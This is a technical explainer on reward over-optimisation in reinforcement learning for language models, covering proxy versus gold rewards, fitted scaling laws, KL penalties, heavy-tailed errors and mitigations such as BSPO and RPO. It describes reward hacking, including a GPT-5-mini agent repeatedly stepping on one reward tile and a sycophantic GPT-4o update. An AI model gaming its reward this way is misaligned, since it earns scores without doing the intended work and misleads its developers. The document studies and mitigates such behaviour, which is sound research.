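# Mitigating reward over-optimisation in reinforcement learning for language models

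## What reward over-optimisation is and how it is measured

Reward over-optimisation is a failure of reinforcement learning in which further training raises the score being maximised but lowers the quality it is meant to measure. It happens because the score only approximates what developers want. Early in training, the approximation is good enough that score and quality rise together, and quality falls only later. Researchers call the score the proxy reward and the best available measure of real quality the gold reward. Most of what they know about the problem comes from plotting one against the other.

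### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on written examples of good answers, which teaches it to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning starts from this fine-tuned model. The copy being trained is called the policy, and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model.

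At each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, the policy writes one or more responses to each, and a reward function gives each response a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Training provides no correct answers at this stage, so the policy learns what scores well by trial and error. This is how it can come to write better answers than the examples it was trained on earlier, and also how it comes across flaws in the reward that its developers never noticed.

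The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is its KL divergence from the reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and the average is over responses sampled from the policy. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two models behave identically. At one nat, a typical response from the policy is about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

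The reward can come from several places. When it has to capture human preference, the standard choice is a Bradley–Terry reward model. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a network with a single numerical output $r$ so that the formula

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

matches the annotators' choices. A response that scores one point higher than its rival should win 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points should win 88 percent. Only differences enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. Reinforcement learning against such a model goes by the name RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

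A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgements as text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds for creative writing, both of which compare pairs of stories. One outputs only a verdict, A or B, and the other writes out reasoning first. In other systems, the judge grades a single response against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge accepts as met.

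For mathematics and code, a program called a verifier can check the model's output. It runs the tests, or compares the final answer with a known one, and returns 1 or 0. Training with this reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains that the reward is still a proxy: the verifier checks only the answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a proof.

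Two algorithms do most of the updating. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces responses that beat the prediction. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, drops the second network and compares each response with others for the same prompt. If the policy samples $G$ responses and they earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

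$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and the update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose that a verifier accepts two responses out of eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight, or none, every numerator is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing.

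Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards hardly vary, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's biases. This matters for over-optimisation when a judge gives graded scores. Once a policy's responses to a prompt are all about equally good, the remaining differences in their scores mostly reflect quirks of the judge, and the division scales them up to the same size as real differences in quality.

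### Why a validation set does not reveal it

Over-optimisation resembles overfitting, but the two need different tests. A policy overfits when its good scores on training prompts do not carry over to new prompts under the same reward. A developer can detect this with an ordinary validation split, which keeps the scorer and changes the prompts. An over-optimised policy passes this test because it has become better at earning the proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones. Only a different scorer can show that its responses are getting worse. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert accordingly treats over-optimisation as a problem of measurement and overfitting as one of generalisation.

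*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the training judge failed to reveal over-optimisation, even on prompts outside the training set. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, the policy was also tested on HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,000 new prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini marked each test answer to give a proxy score, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked it to give a gold score. Sonnet costs twenty times as much, which made it too expensive to use at every training step. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent and began to fall, while the proxy score on the same answers kept climbing to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. Anyone watching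 only the proxy score would have let the run continue through another 360 steps of decline. In a parallel run on science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The gap on its own proves little. A lenient judge scores higher than a strict one from the first step, before any training has happened. Yang and colleagues therefore disregard the size of the gap and look at direction. A fixed bias in either judge moves its whole curve up or down, and cannot make one curve bend downwards while the other rises. (A gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes could, and they say so.)

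Bai and colleagues at Anthropic built a cheaper version of the same test in 2022. They split one set of human preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. They then ran reinforcement learning against one model, the training model, and scored the policy with both that model and the other, the test model. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, gains on the training model stopped carrying over to the test model at about 150,000 training samples. Because both models were trained on the same kind of data from the same kind of annotator, this design can detect the accidental errors of one reward model but will miss any bias that the annotators shared.

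Reward over-optimisation has also affected production systems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. According to Lambert's account of the company's post-mortem, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users in a trial preferred it. Expert testers had said it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy.

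The term "reward hacking" is better kept for the behaviour in which a policy gains reward through a flaw in the scoring rather than through better work, though many authors use it for all of this. Hacking can occur without further training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put GPT-5-mini in a small text grid. The designer wants the agent to complete laps, but the agent earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile. Over-optimisation, by contrast, describes the state of a training run, and establishing it requires a curve.

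### The gold-model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the source of the curve most people now cite. People had often seen over-optimisation before, but nobody had measured it carefully, because a smooth curve needs a very large number of quality judgements and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, used a model instead of humans to make these judgements.

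"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the ground truth. This gold model replaced human annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 family against a proxy, without using the gold score. Because gold scores required no human labelling, they could score the policy with both models throughout optimisation.

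They optimised against the proxy in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting KL divergence from the starting policy is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for a thousand samples. The reinforcement learning used PPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. To make scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance.

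One prompt in the best-of-n runs was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred samples, the proxy's highest score was 0.90, for an answer about a tornado that the gold model scored at −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, but averages over many prompts gave smooth curves in which the gold score rose, flattened and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

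### The fitted laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the curves became simple when they plotted gold reward against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and not against the divergence itself. For best-of-n sampling they fitted

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with $R(0) = 0$. In both, $\alpha$ governs how fast gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ how soon the errors of the proxy catch up. The constants differ between the methods and between reward models. The authors had settled on the best-of-n form with data up to about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment out to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats, where the form still held. The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at the origin, so it probably fails for very small $d$.

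Both peaks follow from setting the derivative to zero. For best-of-n sampling the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta},$$

and gold reward is back at its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the distance to the peak. For reinforcement learning the derivative is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which vanishes where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Hence

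$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = d^*\bigl(\alpha - (\alpha - \beta)\bigr) = \beta d^*,$$

and the gain has gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance to the peak.

As an illustration, with round numbers that do not come from the paper, let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$ in the reinforcement-learning law. Gold reward peaks at about 3.1, at $d^* = e^{2.33} \approx 10.3$, or about 106 nats. It returns to zero near $d = 28$, where the policy has a high proxy score but no gain in gold reward despite the long run. Overshooting the peak loses more than stopping short of it by the same factor. For any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a run that stops at half the peak distance achieves 85 percent of the best possible gain, whereas one that continues to twice the distance achieves only 61 percent.

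In the runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to steps and the law also describes how reward changed over the run. Adding a KL penalty in this set-up had much the same effect as stopping earlier. KL divergence is not a sound basis for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score, because a policy can drift in many directions that have nothing to do with reward.

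Why should gold reward fall, when it could simply level off? Suppose first that the proxy is just gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold. With equal variances that is half a point. It is disappointing, but it is never negative, so ordinary noise opens a gap between the curves and cannot turn the gold curve down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to something else: optimisation carries the policy to kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training, where its rules of thumb stop working. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, it will go on rewarding length well past the point where length helps.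 On this reading $\beta$ measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar text.

The reading has a consequence for training in several rounds. Suppose that developers split a run into $k$ rounds and train a fresh reward model on new labels before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, each round covers $d/k$, and the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

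With the illustrative numbers, two rounds instead of one would raise gold reward at $d = 10.3$ from 3.1 to 5.2. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and it must break down for large $k$. In the formula, the benefit comes from the extra term, which arises from renewing the reward model. If the reward model stays the same, the law depends only on the total distance, and dividing the run into rounds gains nothing.

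### What larger reward models and more data change

Larger proxy reward models gave a higher peak, reached at a larger distance $d$. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit all sizes, and only $\beta$ shrank, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Because the peak distance depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a modest reduction in $\beta$ can move the peak much further out. In the illustrative example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from $d = 10.3$ to $d = 20.1$ and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0.

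More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for one pass and 0.693 for guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The paper tested only these two policy sizes.

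Gao and colleagues found no neat law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, they find that the attainable gain in gold reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Responses can be modelled as random draws with normally distributed quality. A budget of $K$ nats lets a policy pick the best of about $e^K$ draws, and the best of $N$ draws beats the average by about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations, so the gain is about $\sqrt{2K}$. But this requires knowing which draw is best. Comparing every pair among $m$ responses takes about $m^2/2$ comparisons, so $M$ comparisons can rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. Past $K \approx \log M$, the gain stops growing because the policy has run through the ranked responses and the comparisons provide no further information.

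The experiments testing this used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gold reward very well ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest proxy), far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. $\log M$ did nearly as well at 0.990, and for the smallest proxy the difference was not significant. Under either fit, the peak gold reward grows slowly with more comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. The experiments covered best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of samples that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, but no policy training. Since real reinforcement learning wastes much of its KL divergence, a budget of $\log M$ nats (about 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons) is not a suitable setting for a PPO run.

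### Limits of the set-up

The gold reward in these experiments is itself a model, and its scores can differ from human preferences. In the riddle about holes and water, the proxy's top-scoring answer among 30,000 samples was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues' main stated limitation is that their design cannot measure this second mismatch, between the gold labels and what people want. Their gold model's labels are also perfectly consistent, unlike those of human annotators. When Aouad and colleagues instead drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, about a third of the labels flipped, and the fits became slightly worse.

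A newer and larger gold model does not remove the difficulty. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on Reddit votes for stories, and it agreed with 79 percent of held-out votes. But people wrote those stories, and nobody knows how well the model judges the output of a policy after hundreds of steps of optimisation, which is what it is needed for. In one pairing of policy and judge, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used three frontier models from different companies as their reference and had a similar problem. Strong judges who marked by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while those without it preferred the model from before training. Because the proxy and the reference used the same rubric, both missed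 whatever it left out.

Çağatan and Zhao used toy environments where the program computes the true reward exactly and hides it from the agent. They trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on a visible reward. The visible reward rose, while the hidden reward failed to improve and sometimes got worse, so errors by a fallible judge can't explain the divergence. However, they don't report the familiar pattern in which the true reward rises and then falls. The models settled early on locally rewarded behaviour and never found the safe behaviour, which makes this a failure of exploration more than of optimising too far.

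It is less clear how far the fitted laws extend. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning form also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with win rates as judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The constants may not carry over as well. They come from GPT-3-era policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, on one set of prompts, with mostly default PPO settings, before anyone trained language models at scale to reason at length before answering. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so a hundred nats is a much larger change per token in a paragraph than in many pages of reasoning. In their 2026 rubric experiments, Yang and Mahmoud and their colleagues do find gold scores that peak and then fall in current models under GRPO, but they plot the scores against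 training steps and give no value of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to compare with the old ones.

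## Penalising distance from the starting model

Developers using RLHF usually subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy near text that the reward model can judge. The penalty is a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, so a response that the starting model would be unlikely to produce needs a higher score to offset it.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much less accurate a reward model becomes on unfamiliar text. They collected the responses that a policy wrote during a PPO run and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. Then they checked whether the proxy reward model picked the same winner as a gold model. Where every token was plausible given the reward model's training data, the two agreed 76 percent of the time, about as often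 as on the proxy's own test set. Where at least one token was implausible, they agreed 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two more runs with other random seeds gave 72 against 62 percent and 75 against 59. Responses with implausible tokens became more common as training went on, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the policy having had longer to find the proxy's errors.

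### The penalised objective and its solution

With the penalty, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is the price of one nat in points of reward. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the scaling laws.) The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

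To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and put this into the objective. What remains is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. So the best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. One extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to other responses at $\beta = 1$, and 55 times as likely at $\beta = 0.25$.

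Suppose that one response in a hundred from the reference model contains an exploit, such as a phrase that the reward model overrates. It earns a proxy reward of 3, and every ordinary answer earns 1. Under the best policy, the exploit's share of outputs is

$$\frac{0.01\, e^{3/\beta}}{0.01\, e^{3/\beta} + 0.99\, e^{1/\beta}}.$$

| $\beta$ | Share of outputs with the exploit | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward |
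|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 4.3 | 2.94 |

A large penalty coefficient keeps the exploit rare, and a small one lets it dominate the model's answers. Even a model that always produces the exploit has a KL divergence of only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from the reference model, less than best-of-n sampling reaches with a thousand samples. If the exploit were instead an excellent answer that the reference model finds one time in a hundred and that deserves its 3 points, every number in the table would stay the same, because the formula takes only an answer's reference probability and proxy reward into account. The penalty doesn't distinguish exploits from good answers, so it holds back rare good answers just as strongly.

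### The penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty at several values of $\beta$, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Penalised runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence as the run without a penalty, but their divergence levelled off at a lower value, so the effect resembled early stopping. At the same divergence, proxy reward was higher in the penalised runs. The penalty therefore widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, which is why their other runs did not use it.

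This result is strange. If two policies are equally far from the start and equally good, the one with the higher proxy reward has only gained more from the proxy's errors. A penalised run needs more steps to cover the same distance, and perhaps the policy learns to exploit the proxy during the extra steps. The pattern can't hold for every reward model, because if the proxy matched the gold model perfectly, more proxy reward at the same distance would mean more gold reward.

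Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also point out that PPO's objective implicitly penalises distance from a recent version of the policy, which slows drift from the starting model even in their runs without an explicit penalty. In their experiments, this implicit penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit one, and they do not know why.

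If the penalty works like early stopping, it also has the same practical difficulty. A developer has to choose $\beta$ instead of a stopping step, and cannot choose either well from the proxy reward alone.

### Heavy-tailed errors

There are also conditions under which the penalty gives no protection at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the reward model's error, and show that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

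$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. If the proxy reward of the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed, then some policy reaches any average reward one cares to name with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs it. Choose a very high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds roughly $c$ or more to the average. The cost in nats is about

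$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{\Pr(U > t)},$$

and for a heavy tail this goes to zero as $t$ increases.

Suppose the starting model's responses receive a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so that rewards above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. Raising that frequency to once in a hundred adds about 10 points or more to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy can get the same gain with only 0.0013 nats by raising the frequency of rewards above 100,000 from one in ten billion to one in ten thousand. If the tail were light, with probability $e^{-t}$, reaching either of these final frequencies would require about 10 nats.

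Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time, so its true utility hardly changes while its proxy reward grows without limit. This has been called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The closed-form solution also fails, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$ and the penalised objective has no maximum.

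The theory is much more favourable for light tails. If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. But this is hard to reconcile with gold curves that turn down. Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. The result for heavy tails does not assume independence.

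The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores were approximately normal for 16,000 short texts written by Llama-7B-chat, but harder to classify for 30,000 strings of random tokens. A direct search for high-scoring token strings raised the reward only from 0.33 to 2.24. The string it found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would move the language model 13 nats from its starting point and raise average reward by less than 0.03. These reward models therefore seem safe from the catastrophic case, although light-tailed rewards only suggest, and don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Even with heavy tails, the catastrophic policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and the researchers think training would more likely produce a different kind.

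This failure cannot occur when the reward is bounded, as it is with any verifier that returns 0 or 1. GRPO's normalisation also limits the effect of extreme rewards. In a group of eight responses, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, however large the reward behind it. The online post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests capping how many times likelier any action may become. A cap of 100 would rule out the construction above, which makes one-in-a-million events ten thousand times likelier. None of these measures prevents ordinary over-optimisation, such as the exploit in the table, which never earned more than 3 points.

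### Penalising unfamiliar tokens

The area around the reference model and the area that the reward model can judge overlap without coinciding. A tight penalty keeps the policy out of areas where the reward model is reliable, and a loose one lets it into areas where it is not. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which Dai and colleagues propose, tries to mark out the reliable region directly. It has four steps:

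1. Train the reward model with two outputs. One is the usual score. The other predicts the next token of the responses in the preference data, and its predictions are called the behaviour policy.
2. During PPO, look up each token that the policy writes. If the behaviour policy gives it a probability above 0.0001, the token counts as supported.
3. Train PPO's value network, which predicts future reward, as usual after supported tokens. After an unsupported token, set its target to −15, below any value that a response could really earn.
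4. Compute advantages from these values and update the policy. Unsupported tokens now look like terrible moves.

BSPO adds no penalty for a supported token, however rare the token was under the starting model. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version with the threshold set to zero, the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. The published algorithm also keeps an ordinary KL penalty, so in practice BSPO supplements that penalty.

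To test it, they trained a gold model of 8 billion parameters on 57,000 preference pairs, relabelled 30,000 pairs with it, and trained proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on the new labels. The policy was Alpaca-7B. With BSPO, gold reward rose throughout training for all three proxies and reached the highest level of any method. With most of the other methods, which included plain PPO and PPO with a KL penalty, gold reward peaked and then fell. Unsupported tokens became more common in the runs that over-optimised but stayed rare under BSPO. Runs with KL penalties of different strengths began to over-optimise at shorter distances than BSPO ever did. Distance alone therefore does not determine how much gold reward a policy can reach, even if changing the strength of a KL penalty made no difference to that amount in 2022.

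A second experiment used GPT-4o instead of the gold model to judge responses, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original preference data. Plain PPO won 51 percent of comparisons with the starting model after 79 steps and 47 percent after 158, while BSPO won 58 percent and then 62 percent. PPO's four-point decline is small, though the paper calls it severe. This experiment included no run with a KL penalty, so the evidence that BSPO outperforms the penalty comes only from tests with the synthetic gold model.

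BSPO also depends on how well the behaviour policy is calibrated. Thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. BSPO can't correct errors that the reward model makes on familiar text. A prompt unlike anything in the preference data may have no supported response. Because the check works token by token, a padded answer made of ordinary words can pass it. In the experiments, though, BSPO's answers stayed moderate in length while plain PPO's approached the maximum.

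### A supervised loss as a regulariser

The closed-form solution is also the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Every policy is the best one for some reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

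$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $a^+$ is the preferred response, $a^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function.

DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, but this is not enough to prevent over-optimisation. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data consist of one comparison, in which the best response beat the middling one. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the middling response has probability zero, regardless of how the other two share the remaining probability, so a policy that gives the worst response half the time still minimises the loss.

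Their remedy starts from a contest between the policy and an adversary that chooses the reward model:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \left\{ \eta \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \right) + \mathcal{L}(r) \right\}$$

$\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual loss for fitting annotators' choices, and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline that the data cover well, such as the preferred responses themselves. The adversary has to fit the data, but where the data don't determine the reward, it picks the values that are worst for the policy, so a response that no annotator has compared with anything is not assumed to be good.

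As it stands, this would be awkward to train. But under some regularity conditions on the set of reward models, the order of max and min can be swapped, and the inner problem is then the penalised objective with its known solution. Substituting that solution reduces the whole expression to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[-\log \pi(a \mid x)],$$

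averaged over the data. The new term is an ordinary supervised loss on the baseline responses. In the example with three responses, it moves all the probability to the best one. Changing $\beta$ in DPO only rescales the gradient from each pair, whereas the supervised term changes its direction. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). They prove that its shortfall in true reward, compared with any policy that the data cover, shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons.

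RPO's measured gains are modest. In experiments on models of about 7 billion parameters from two families, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO in 56 percent of comparisons for one family and 54 percent for the other. With 150 test prompts for each, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. On the 805-question benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2 to 23.3 percent for one family and from 15.4 to 15.5 percent for the other.

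As evidence that RPO reduces over-optimisation, the paper reports that preferred responses keep a higher probability under RPO than under DPO, but RPO's added loss directly trains the policy to raise that probability. The paper does not plot gold reward against proxy reward. Dai and colleagues argue that DPO's problem is really a form of overfitting, because DPO never uses a reward model to score new responses from the policy. In their comparison, RPO won 67 percent of the time against an over-optimised PPO policy but only 30 percent against BSPO. The supervised term is soundly derived for learning from a fixed set of preferences, but neither the proof nor these experiments cover its use in PPO or GRPO.

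### Resetting the reference model

Developers of recent reasoning models train them for thousands of steps and want them to end up far from the starting model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001, replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The first round of reinforcement learning for R1 used the same coefficient and replacement interval. DeepSeek explains that the policy can move far from the original reference over so many steps, and that replacing the reference regularly balances exploration and stability. DeepSeek was also concerned that PPO may discourage the long answers that reasoning needs, because it applies the KL penalty at every token and the penalty accumulates over a response. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the divergence directly to the loss.

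With resets, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but no longer how far it can go. Suppose that each stretch of training reached its optimum under the same reward. After $k$ stretches, the policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{kr/\beta}$, the same solution as a single run with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, the exploit's share would rise from 7 percent after one stretch to 36, 80 and 97 percent after two, three and four. Real stretches of 400 steps do not reach their optimum, but the effect is in the same direction. A coefficient of 0.001 also makes the penalty very weak, since one point of reward offsets a thousand nats.

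PPO and GRPO also clip each update, so that once a response's probability has risen by a set factor since it was sampled, raising it further does not improve the training objective. A typical limit is 1.2 times, the value in Dai and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek set the limit at 11 times for R1's first round, after finding that a low limit discarded too much of the gradient. With restraints this loose, protection against over-optimisation has to come from the reward. DeepSeek scored the reasoning tasks with rule-based checks because it had seen policies hack neural reward models in large-scale training. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's second round.

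### Training without a KL term

Verifiers make it easier to do without a penalty, but some developers have dropped it for learned rewards as well. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained Nvidia models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with the KL coefficient set to zero throughout, including about 800 steps of RLHF. Several other choices restrained the policy:

- The reward model had 72 billion parameters, at least five times as many as the policy, and in their tests larger reward models coped better with unfamiliar responses.
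- The RLHF prompts came from the reward model's own training data. Unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.
- Mathematics and competitive programming were left to verifiers. In an early experiment, including mathematics prompts in RLHF cost 2 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark.
- The policy wrote a fresh batch of responses for every gradient step, so no update relied on outdated samples.

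None of these limits the policy's total drift from the starting model; only the length of the run and the learning rate do. The first three make the reward more reliable on the outputs the policy produces, and the fourth keeps the update steps stable.

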